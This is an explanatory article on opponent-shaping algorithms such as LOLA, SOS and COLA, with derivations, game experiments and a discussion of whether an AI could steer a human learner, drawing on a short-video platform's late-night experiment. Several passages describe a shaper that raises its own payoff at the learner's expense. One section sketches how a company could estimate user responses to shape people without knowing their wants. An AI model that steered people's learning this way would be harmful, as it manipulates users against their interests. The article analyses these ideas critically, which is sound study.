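# Opponent-Shaping Algorithms as Models of an AI Steering a Human Learner

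## What it means to steer someone else's learning

Opponent shaping is a family of machine learning methods in which one agent (the shaper) chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent (the learner) learns. An "opponent" here is any other agent in a game, whether partner or rival. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, error and reward. In almost all the experiments since then, the learner has been another program rather than a person, which is the harder case.

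People already use machines that adapt to them while they adapt to the machine. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking score for a random tenth of its users, and it stopped the boost for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The boost raised late-night use by 14.75% in the campaign week, although fewer than one in five of the treated users received a clip. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

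Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the platform's recommender system, which keeps a numerical profile of each user and updates it according to what the user watches. The system had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little evidence about whether they would like them. The sleep reminders supplied that evidence, the feed changed, and people stayed up longer. This is mutual adaptation but not opponent shaping, because the system ranked videos by the user's predicted response to each one (watching, liking, sharing). A shaper would choose tonight's video for its effect on the viewer's behaviour next month.

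### Policies, returns and naive learners

Four terms make that difference exact. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For agent $a$, action $u$ and situation $s$, the notation is

$$\pi^a(u \mid s).$$

A set of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta^a$, determines the policy. A large neural network has billions of them, while a policy for the simplest game below needs only five.

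The expected return is the total reward an agent can expect on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r^1_t\Big].$$

Here $r^1_t$ is agent 1's reward in round $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Agent 1's return depends on both agents' parameters. Otherwise, agent 1 would have no reason to shape agent 2's learning.

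The gradient lists, for each of agent 1's parameters, how steeply its return rises as that parameter increases:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

A naive learner takes a small step in that uphill direction, looks again, and takes another:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Each such change is a learning step, or update, and the number $\delta$ sets its size. The learner is naive only in that it works out the uphill direction as if $\theta^2$ would stay fixed. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), a plain-language account of the same research, says that a standard learning agent treats another learner no differently from a tree.

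### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested their agents on the best-known problem in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are losses, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

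In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can base its next move on the last round. A policy with one round of memory consists of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the opening round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

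Tit-for-tat is one such policy. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 a round, and two players who always defect average −2. A selfish partner does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains one point in the first round and loses two in the next. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, permanent defection against tit-for-tat yields a discounted average of −1.92 a round, compared with −1 for steady cooperation.

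Naive learners seldom learn to cooperate. Across 50 training runs, pairs of them finished with an average payoff of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. Early in training, a randomly initialized policy does not retaliate reliably, so each learner's gradient tends to point toward defection. Once both learners defect in every state, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Training changed the learners' policies but not the payoff table.

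### Leaders, followers and patient players

Tit-for-tat influences the other player because it is predictable. The Stackelberg outcome is game theory's benchmark for how much a predictable player can gain. It is the result when a leader commits first, knowing how the follower will best respond.

A small game shows how a leader can gain by committing to a move. The leader picks Up or Down and a follower picks Left or Right. Up-Left gives the leader 2 points and the follower 1, Up-Right gives them 4 and 0, Down-Left gives 1 and 0, and Down-Right gives 3 and 1. Up always gives the leader one point more than Down, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to Down, the follower does best by playing Right, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between Up and Down, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. If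 the follower then plays Right, the leader averages 3.5, the most it can get by committing.

The leader does not need to announce its strategy to a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies learners that are guaranteed only to do about as well, over many rounds, as the best single action they could have stuck to. Under mild assumptions about the game, a player facing any such learner can secure very nearly the Stackelberg payoff per round by repeating a mixture close to the one it would have committed to. The learner finds its best response to that mixture through experience.

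Many standard learning rules favour whichever action has the best cumulative record. Deng and colleagues found games in which the other player can exploit this to earn strictly more than the Stackelberg payoff when the learner has three or more actions. The player gives up reward for a while to build a record in favour of one action, then gains while the learner keeps favouring that action, until the learner's totals catch up.

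Finding the best way to steer a learner can be computationally hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can come within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff in every game. This holds even when the steering player knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact update rule. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it rules out a general guarantee of near-perfect steering but still allows for profitable steering. The learners in both papers follow mathematical rules, and nobody has written down a person's update rule in this form.

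### Predicting, responding and shaping

A player can take account of another player's learning without shaping it. Suppose Alice, to use OpenAI's names, plays against Bob, a naive learner whose next update will change his parameters by $\Delta\theta^2$. Alice might predict that change, for instance by fitting a model to Bob's past moves, but the prediction alone does not affect him.

She might then choose the best reply to the Bob she expects to meet after the update. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call this method LookAhead. Alice maximises

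$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),$$

with $\Delta\theta^2$ held fixed at the predicted value. Bob's learning is like weather to her: she takes an umbrella, but she does not suppose that the umbrella affects the rain.

Shaping begins when Alice recognises that Bob's update depends on what she does. Bob learns from the rewards he receives, and her policy helps to determine those rewards. She now maximises

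$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2(\theta^1)\big),$$

and the added dependence on $\theta^1$ is the whole difference. If Bob is drifting toward defection, a LookAhead player reckons with a more hostile Bob and responds to him. A shaper asks which policy of its own would make Bob's next step go toward cooperation, and it may accept a lower return now to bring that about. Letcher and colleagues found that in the iterated prisoner's dilemma LookAhead agents mostly defect, while agents that also shape arrive at tit-for-tat. Both kinds of agent start from the same forecast of the opponent's step.

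The second formula includes only Alice's return, so the result need not be good for Bob. When two shapers learn to cooperate, they do so because cooperating happens to increase each one's return.

### What an update can change in a person

A learning step for Bob the program is a change in a list of numbers, but "learning" in a person can mean at least four different changes. Any of them could have happened to the late-night viewer.

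The smallest effect is a change in a single action. For example, a viewer watches a good video that comes up at 1 a.m., but may behave the next day just as they did the week before.

A habit lasts longer. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as well-practised behaviours that a cue triggers automatically, without the goal in mind. For example, getting into bed might trigger opening the app. The standard test for a habit, developed mainly with animals, is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. This test transfers poorly to people. According to *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis of research on habit and alcoholism, experimenters struggle to induce habits in human volunteers at all, and most behaviour lies between habit and deliberate choice.

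Beliefs and preferences matter when someone does have a goal in mind. Decision theory separates them with a simple sum, in which the value of watching is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(\text{watch}, s).$$

$P(s)$ is how likely the viewer thinks each possibility is, such as the next video being a good one, and $U$ is how much the viewer values the result. If the feed improves and the viewer comes to expect better videos, $P$ has changed. If the viewer comes to care more about videos and less about sleep while their expectations stay the same, $U$ has changed, which is a preference change in the sense used here. Both changes can produce the same behavior. One way to distinguish them is to correct the viewer's expectations and see whether they return to their old choice.

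Asking whether a machine altered someone's preferences or only their behaviour makes sense only if preferences are more than patterns of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, any lasting shift in what people choose is a preference change. Most economists have since gone back to treating preferences as psychological. Asking about manipulation also requires the psychological notion, because it presupposes that people can be led to act against what they value.

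The shaping formulas don't distinguish between changes in a learner's habits, beliefs and desires. Alice's calculation uses Bob's parameters, the direction they will move, and how that movement affects her payoff. If the parameters describe how often a person opens an app, then a new habit, a corrected belief and a new desire can all appear as the same increase. This caused no problem in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, because the researchers had fixed the learner's payoffs and only the policy could change. A person's payoffs may not stay fixed.

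More data on behaviour would not by itself reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's policy as the product of two hidden parts: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with whatever biases the person has. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any observed policy, given a suitable planner. Someone who watches videos until 4 a.m. may love videos and pursue them competently, or may want sleep and be very bad at getting it. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because an account in which the person has the opposite desires and always acts against them is about as simple as the sensible one. The theorem concerns a policy at one moment, but the problem carries over to change. If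 neither the old policy nor the new one reveals what the person wanted, comparing them cannot reveal it either. Inferring wants from behaviour requires added assumptions about how people plan. Humans constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another, and they often agree.

The sleep campaign illustrates the difficulty in real data. Luo and colleagues separated what the feed offered from how often users watched it. The offers shifted toward categories that had been associated with celebrity content before the campaign, which is consistent with the feed revising its profiles. But users also became more likely to watch what they were offered, in nearly every category. Luo and colleagues interpret this as better matching to existing tastes, though they acknowledge that they could not observe those tastes directly. In support, they note that viewing of live streams, which run outside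 the short-video feed, did not rise. This is decent evidence against a general attachment to the platform, but it does not rule out a growing appetite for short videos or a new habit of opening the app in bed.

Shaping a human learner raises two questions. The first is whether opponent-shaping algorithms describe something an AI could do to a person, given that it would have to estimate from the outside how the person learns. The second is whether doing so would manipulate the person's preferences or change only what the person does and expects. The research has moved from policies defined by five numbers to language models, as in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), but the learners are still artificial.

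## LOLA: optimising through a learner's next update

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) turns the idea of shaping into a rule that a program can follow. Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on learners that were also programs. In the basic form of LOLA, the shaper, Alice, knows all of both players' payoffs and all the current parameters of the learner, Bob.

### Deriving the rule

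Alice's objective is her return after Bob has taken one more learning step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2).$$

She assumes that Bob is a naive learner, so his step follows the uphill direction of his own return, with step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Alice can influence this step only because her parameters $\theta^1$ appear on the right-hand side.

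For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the objective:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The right-hand side is Alice's current return plus the change in it from Bob's next update. If that update raises his probability of cooperating by 0.1, and her return rises by 3 per unit of that probability, the update adds about 0.3 to her return.

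To improve this sum, Alice needs its gradient with respect to her own parameters, $\theta^1$. Her present return contributes the gradient that a naive learner would follow. The value of Bob's movement is a product whose factors both depend on $\theta^1$, so the product rule gives two more terms. The first describes how Alice can change Bob's step. The second holds his step fixed and describes how her policy changes its value to her, which is the correction that LookAhead makes. Foerster and colleagues dropped the LookAhead correction to concentrate on shaping, and Letcher and colleagues later restored it.

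Substituting Bob's naive step into what remains gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\underbrace{\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}}_{\text{what Bob's policy is worth to Alice}}\ \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{how Alice tilts Bob's slope}}$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ gives how much Alice gains from a small change in each of Bob's parameters. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ is a matrix of second derivatives, each giving how much one component of Bob's gradient changes when Alice changes one of her parameters. In OpenAI's plain-language account, the product measures how Alice can change Bob's learning step to raise her own reward. The product is zero if Bob's policy doesn't affect her reward or if her policy doesn't affect his learning.

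Alice also assumes the value of $\eta$. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method's consistency, calls it the look-ahead rate and notes that it may differ from the opponent's actual learning rate.

### A game with two numbers

A very small game shows the rule at work. Alice chooses a number $x$ and Bob chooses a number $y$, with payoffs

$$V^1=y-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2,\qquad V^2=-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-x)^2-x.$$

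Suppose that $x$ is the number of messages Alice sends Bob and $y$ is the time he spends answering them, both measured from their usual levels. Alice wants Bob's time, but she would rather not change how many messages she sends. Bob wants the time he spends to match the number of messages, and each extra message is a burden to him.

If both are naive learners, Alice follows the slope $-x$ and Bob follows the slope $x-y$. She settles at $x=0$, he follows her to $y=0$, and both get 0. A LookAhead player in Alice's position would also settle at $x=0$, because she treats Bob's next move as fixed, which leaves her slope at $-x$.

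With LOLA, Alice also accounts for her effect on Bob's next update. One more unit of $y$ raises Alice's payoff by 1, and one more unit of $x$ raises Bob's slope by 1, so the shaping term is $\eta\times1\times1$. With a look-ahead rate of $\eta=0.5$, Alice's slope becomes $-x+0.5$ and she settles at $x=0.5$. Bob follows her to $y=0.5$. Alice's payoff is now $0.5-0.125=0.375$ and Bob's is $-0.5$.

If both players start at zero, update at the same moment and use a step size of 0.5, the path looks like this:

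| Updates so far | $x$ | $y$ | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.05 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| Settled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |

Alice loses a little on her first move, because she raises $x$ before Bob has responded. She recovers the loss as soon as he starts to adapt.

Each of Bob's updates improves his payoff for the current $x$. When $x$ is 0.25, for example, moving $y$ from 0 to 0.125 raises his payoff from −0.281 to −0.258. But Alice raises $x$ again in the same round, which lowers his payoff by more than he has just gained. He finishes half a point worse off, even though his payoff function never changes. A shaper can therefore harm a learner without changing what the learner values.

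If the $-x$ in Bob's payoff becomes $+x$, he enjoys the extra messages. His slope is still $x-y$ and Alice's calculation is unchanged, so both players follow the same path, but Bob now finishes with $+0.5$. The LOLA update depends on how Bob's learning responds to Alice, and that response is the same whether her influence helps or hurts him. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell the two cases apart.

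A Stackelberg leader who knew that Bob would eventually match any $x$ would choose $x=1$, get 0.5 and leave Bob with −1. LOLA gets Alice only part of the way to this outcome because, with a look-ahead rate of 0.5, she expects Bob to cover half the distance to his best response in one update. With a look-ahead rate of 1, she would reach the Stackelberg outcome.

### How the shaping term leads to tit-for-tat

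In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same term can make cooperation pay for Bob. Suppose, as a simplification, that Alice cooperates with probability $p$ after Bob has cooperated and with probability $q$ after he has defected. Under the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating costs Bob 1 point in the current round, and Alice's cooperation is worth 2 points to him in the next. With his other moves held fixed, one more cooperative move changes his return by

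$$-1+2\gamma(p-q).$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.96, this is positive only if $p-q$ exceeds about 0.52. If $p$ and $q$ are picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, that happens only about 11% of the time. Most randomly initialised versions of Alice therefore teach Bob to defect.

A naive Alice does not deliberately shape Bob's learning. Cooperating loses her a point a round, so unless Bob already retaliates, she learns to lower both $p$ and $q$. Alice gains when Bob cooperates, and his slope toward cooperation rises with $p$ and falls with $q$, so the shaping term pushes $p$ up and $q$ down, toward tit-for-tat. If the gap between $p$ and $q$ passes 0.52, Bob's self-interest leads him to cooperate.

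Both players in the experiments were programs with five-probability policies, and the main comparison was between pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of naive agents. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues reported an 81.0% probability of playing tit-for-tat for LOLA pairs and 20.8% for naive pairs. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, and naive pairs averaged −1.98. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, because that would have raised their average to about −1.8. The rewards are clearer evidence, and they show that LOLA pairs cooperated almost all the time.

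Nobody had programmed the LOLA agents to reciprocate, whereas earlier methods for producing cooperation built reciprocity in by hand, for instance by training a cooperative policy and a defecting one and switching between them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results in machine learning, records that the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat.

These results used exact slopes, which require a formula for each player's return. Foerster and colleagues also derived a version that estimates the slopes from sampled games. It reached tit-for-tat with a probability of 66.4% and an average reward of −1.17, which is weaker than the exact version's result but still much better than that of naive pairs.

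The rule also helped in a game where the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Naive learners kept adjusting to exploit each other's latest bias and never settled. LOLA agents reached the equilibrium with a probability of 98.8%. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that if it departs from 50/50 to exploit a bias, its opponent can exploit that departure at the next step.

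### One shaper and one naive learner

Two LOLA agents shape each other, which is a poor analogy for a machine steering someone who is not steering back. The unequal pairing comes closer. Foerster and colleagues reported these average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's first:

| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
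| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Against a naive learner, the LOLA agent gets −1.28 and the learner gets −1.54, which is still much better than the −1.99 the learner would get against another naive learner. The learner's payoffs were fixed, so shaping changed only its policy. The same algorithm helped the learner here and harmed it in the two-number game because the payoffs differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice benefits from giving Bob the behaviour he wants in return for the behaviour she wants.

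Later shaping methods have often had a similar effect. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that in earlier experiments, adding a learning-aware agent to a group of naive learners often improved outcomes for all of them.

The table also shows why a selfish agent would adopt LOLA, since it earns more with LOLA than with naive learning whether its opponent is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. Second-order LOLA tests whether this incentive leads to an arms race in which agents shape the shapers. It assumes that the opponent is itself a LOLA agent and differentiates through the opponent's shaping step. Against a LOLA agent, it received −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA gets, and its opponent also did worse.

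*Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this as a sign that the arms race between equally capable agents is short, and that they might settle into a stable state of mutual shaping. One small game played with one step size is weak evidence for that. Foerster and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching widely over strategies instead of following gradients.

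A round-robin tournament gives some evidence that the shaper's model of the learner need not be exact. LOLA's opponents included several older learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following the gradient of its return. LOLA's assumption about how these opponents learned was therefore wrong in detail, but LOLA still earned the highest average reward of any entrant in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies.

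### Learning Bob's policy by watching him

An opponent would rarely hand over its parameters. Foerster and colleagues therefore let Alice estimate them from Bob's behaviour, a step known as opponent modelling:

$$\hat\theta^2=\arg\max_{\theta^2}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta^2}(u^2_t\mid s_t).$$

Alice picks the parameters under which Bob's observed moves are most probable. If Bob cooperated in 18 of the 20 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, she estimates his probability of cooperating in that situation as 0.9. She then uses the estimated parameters $\hat\theta^2$ in the LOLA update in place of Bob's true parameters. Because Bob keeps learning, she keeps refitting the model to his most recent moves.

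The test was the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector one point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent two points, so agents that grab everything average zero. Both agents were recurrent neural networks, so neither could calculate the slopes exactly.

Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. When LOLA agents could see each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were of their own colour. When they had to model each other from observed play, this fell to about 60%. Counting both players, a collected coin yields an average of 0 points at 50%, 0.2 at 60% and 0.6 at 80%, so agents that had to model each other kept only about a third of the gain over naive learners.

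Foerster and colleagues attribute the loss to errors in the estimated parameters, which make the estimated slopes noisier and bias them. An observer cannot work out a neural network's parameters from its behaviour alone, because many different settings produce the same behaviour. OpenAI adds that training with opponent modelling could be unstable, and that LOLA in general needed large batches of complete games, which took a lot of memory and computation.

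Opponent modelling also estimates only Bob's policy. Alice still had access to his reward function and relied on an assumption about how he learned. OpenAI described inferring an opponent's rewards from its observed learning as future work.

### What a machine could know about a person

Applying the LOLA update to a person would require knowing how the machine's return depends on what the person does, how the person behaves now, and how the machine will affect the person's next update. The return is easy to measure. For example, a video service can count the minutes people watch.

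It can also predict present behaviour reasonably well, at least in simple settings. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, with values that drifted over time. A recurrent neural network fitted to some of the participants predicted 68.3% of the other participants' choices, compared with 25% expected by chance. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, report that even networks of one to four units often beat classical models of how people and animals make decisions. The participants in both studies were learning, but no machine was steering them.

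The learning rule is a harder problem. In the study of 862 people, the best conventional model stored a running value for each option, adjusted it toward each new reward, and predicted 60.6% of choices. Eckstein and colleagues then replaced its update equations with flexible neural networks but kept the running values, which raised the figure only to 60.8%. The model matched the recurrent network only when they gave it a richer memory of past rewards and choices. For example, participants tended to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue, while a model using a running average tends to predict the opposite. An update rule that uses only the latest result and a current estimate leaves out part of how people learn.

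Naive learning in LOLA's sense has some support in animals. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, studied 31 mice learning from scratch to turn a wheel in response to an image. A rule that follows the gradient of expected reward fitted their choices better than a standard value-learning rule. But the mice differed greatly from a learner that takes steps of a fixed size. They learned the left and right sides of the task at different speeds, their learning rates changed during training, and they tended to do worse after an error.

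People do not seem to have a fixed step size either. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave three learning tasks to the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30. The average fitted learning rate for good outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third, and a person's rate in one task did not predict their rate in another. Estimates can shift even when the same task is repeated. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) describe earlier studies in which the reliability of fitted learning rates was mostly poor to moderate, though it was good in one task that measured them directly from people's predictions. These rates describe how fast a person revises an estimate of value, which is not the same quantity as $\eta$, but they still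 suggest that a machine could not measure someone's speed of learning once and reuse the number elsewhere. In the two-number game, Alice settles at whatever rate she assumes, so an elevenfold error in that rate, as large as the gap between 0.07 and 0.77, would put $x$ off by the same factor.

Not knowing what the person wants might seem to be the largest gap. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) showed that an observer can infer a learner's reward function by watching it improve, if the observer assumes that the learner follows the gradient of its return. They tested this only on simulated learners. Some assumption about the learner is necessary, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the evidence on human learning gives little reason to trust this one. Even if applied perfectly, the method would miss the $-x$ term in Bob's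 payoff in the two-number game, which determines whether he gains or loses, because that term never affects his updates.

But a shaper does not need to know what the learner wants. In the LOLA update, Bob's payoffs and step size appear only in the product $\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, which is how much his next step changes when Alice changes her policy. Alice could measure this. If she raises $x$ by 0.25 and his next step grows by 0.125, the ratio is 0.5, and she can use that ratio to shape him without knowing his payoffs or step size. A company that randomly varies what its users see can estimate responses of this kind. The Chinese video platform's experiment with sleep reminders measured one such response across 200,000 people, though its aim was not to steer them.

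This is the most plausible way to apply LOLA to human learners, but it has practical limits. A randomised experiment gives an average over many people, while LOLA's update concerns one learner at one moment. In the experiments with sampled games, the programs played 4,000 games in parallel and updated their policies only between batches. A person learns during the measurement, and nobody can return them to their earlier state to try a different $x$. If people's responses depend on a long memory of past rewards, as the study of 862 people indicates, a ratio measured last month may also be out of date.

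Some people may not be naive learners. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, a paper in behavioural economics, models a mixture of players who adapt to their own past results and players who forecast how their opponents will behave. The farsighted forecasters act now to influence what an opponent learns. Such a person might notice that answering more messages brings more messages, and stop. LOLA cannot detect this from the outcome, because Alice's shaping term depends on the response she has assumed. If Bob held $y$ at 0, she would still raise $x$ to 0.5 and end up with −0.125.

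## What happens when the shaper misjudges the learner

A LOLA shaper loses a little against a Bob who never responds, but both can lose much more if Bob is shaping too. Researchers traced LOLA's failures to its assumptions about the other player and published three corrections between 2018 and 2022. They tested these on programs with fixed payoffs, so training could change only the learners' policies.

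### Two players who each expect the other to yield

Letcher and colleagues demonstrated the first failure with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. Alice pedals with force $x$ and Bob with force $y$, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The riders move together when $x+y$ is near zero, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards:

$$V^1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad V^2=2y-(x+y)^2.$$

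Two naive learners both have the slope $2-2(x+y)$, so they come to rest where $x+y=1$. Their payoffs there add up to zero.

Two LOLA players do not stop at that point. Alice calculates that if she pedals harder, Bob's next update will be to ease off, which would help her. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, her shaping term is $0.1\times(-2)\times(-2)=0.4$, so she pedals harder. Bob makes the same calculation about her. With the LookAhead correction included, they settle at

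$$x+y=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}\approx1.33,$$

where they lose an average of 0.44 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Arrogance hurts the shaper only when the other player pushes back, though. A naive Bob eases off as Alice expects, she pedals harder, and he eases off again, without limit. With a step size of 0.1, her payoff eventually rises by 0.05 per update while his falls by the same amount.

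The loss can be far larger in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which a driver who goes straight gets 1 point if the other swerves, and both get −100 if neither does. It shows that many shaping algorithms approximate a Stackelberg leader, who expects the other player to make the best response. When two such leaders meet, both drive straight because each expects the other to swerve, and both get −100.

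A person and a machine can also reach a deadlock when each holds out for the other to give way. Suppose a company's bargaining software insists on a high price because most customers eventually accept it, while one customer refuses because the software usually lowers its price in the end. Both strategies are based on real patterns in past behaviour, but the sale falls through.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the repair that Letcher and colleagues proposed, mixes LOLA with LookAhead, which predicts the other player's step without trying to influence it:

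$$\text{SOS slope}=\text{LookAhead slope}+p\times\text{shaping term}.$$

Before every update, the algorithm recalculates $p$, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the shaping term. When the shaping term opposes LookAhead, the algorithm lowers $p$ until shaping can cancel only a set fraction of the LookAhead slope. It also lowers $p$ toward 0 as the players approach a point where naive learners would stop.

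In the tandem game at $x+y=1.2$, each rider's LookAhead slope is −0.32 and the shaping term is +0.48. LOLA adds them to get +0.16, which pushes both riders further forward. SOS first multiplies the shaping term by $p$, which is one third with the settings Letcher and colleagues used. The slope is then −0.16, which brings $x+y$ back toward 1.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS players converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. At such a point every naive slope is zero, and a condition on the second derivatives makes it the counterpart of a hilltop for a single learner. The proof covers games with any number of players if the payoffs are smooth and the point is not degenerate. In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS pairs averaged a loss of 0, compared with 0.44 for LOLA pairs. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS pairs still learned tit-for-tat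 about as well as LOLA pairs did.

SOS's guarantee concerns where learning stops, and it does not ensure a good result. In *COLA*'s experiments, pairs of SOS agents still crashed in Chicken. SOS also gives little protection against a player who keeps using LOLA. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021), LOLA exploited SOS in the tandem game. Two SOS players do better than two LOLA players, but each player does better with LOLA whatever the other uses, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A company that expected its users to yield would have no selfish reason to choose SOS, the more restrained method.

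### A learner who is also shaping

LOLA models the other player as a naive learner, which is false whenever that player also uses LOLA. Researchers had suspected that this inconsistency caused the arrogance. Adding more and more levels of reasoning, as second-order LOLA began to do, would remove the inconsistency only if the steps converged, which they may not. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, starting from $x+y=1$, a naive learner takes a step of 0, while the first three levels of LOLA take steps of 4, 12 and 28.

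Consistent LOLA, or COLA, looks directly for two update rules, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are correct about each other:

$$f_1=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2).$$

Alice's and Bob's rules both take the two players' current parameters as input. Each rule must give the right shaping step for the step the other player will actually take.

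COLA represents the players' update rules with two neural networks. Training draws random pairs of parameters, measures the gap between the two sides of each equation, and adjusts the networks to shrink it. The players then use the trained networks to update their policies. COLA needs as much information about the learner as basic LOLA does.

The method removed the inconsistency almost completely in the tandem game, but the arrogance remained. The formulas in *COLA* and in Letcher and colleagues' paper give these resting points for a look-ahead rate of 0.1:

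| Both players use | $x+y$ at rest | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| Consistent shaping | 1.17 | −0.20 |
| SOS | 1 | 0 |

Accurate forecasts remove roughly half of the loss. The rest remains because Bob does ease off a little when Alice pushes, even when each knows the other is shaping. Each gains from pushing, but they lose when both do it. *COLA* concludes that arrogance is a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

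Consistency helped more in the Ultimatum game. A proposer splits $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. If the responder rejects the unequal split, both get nothing. A naive responder learns to accept it, since $2 is better than nothing, and the proposer learns to offer it. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the equal split.

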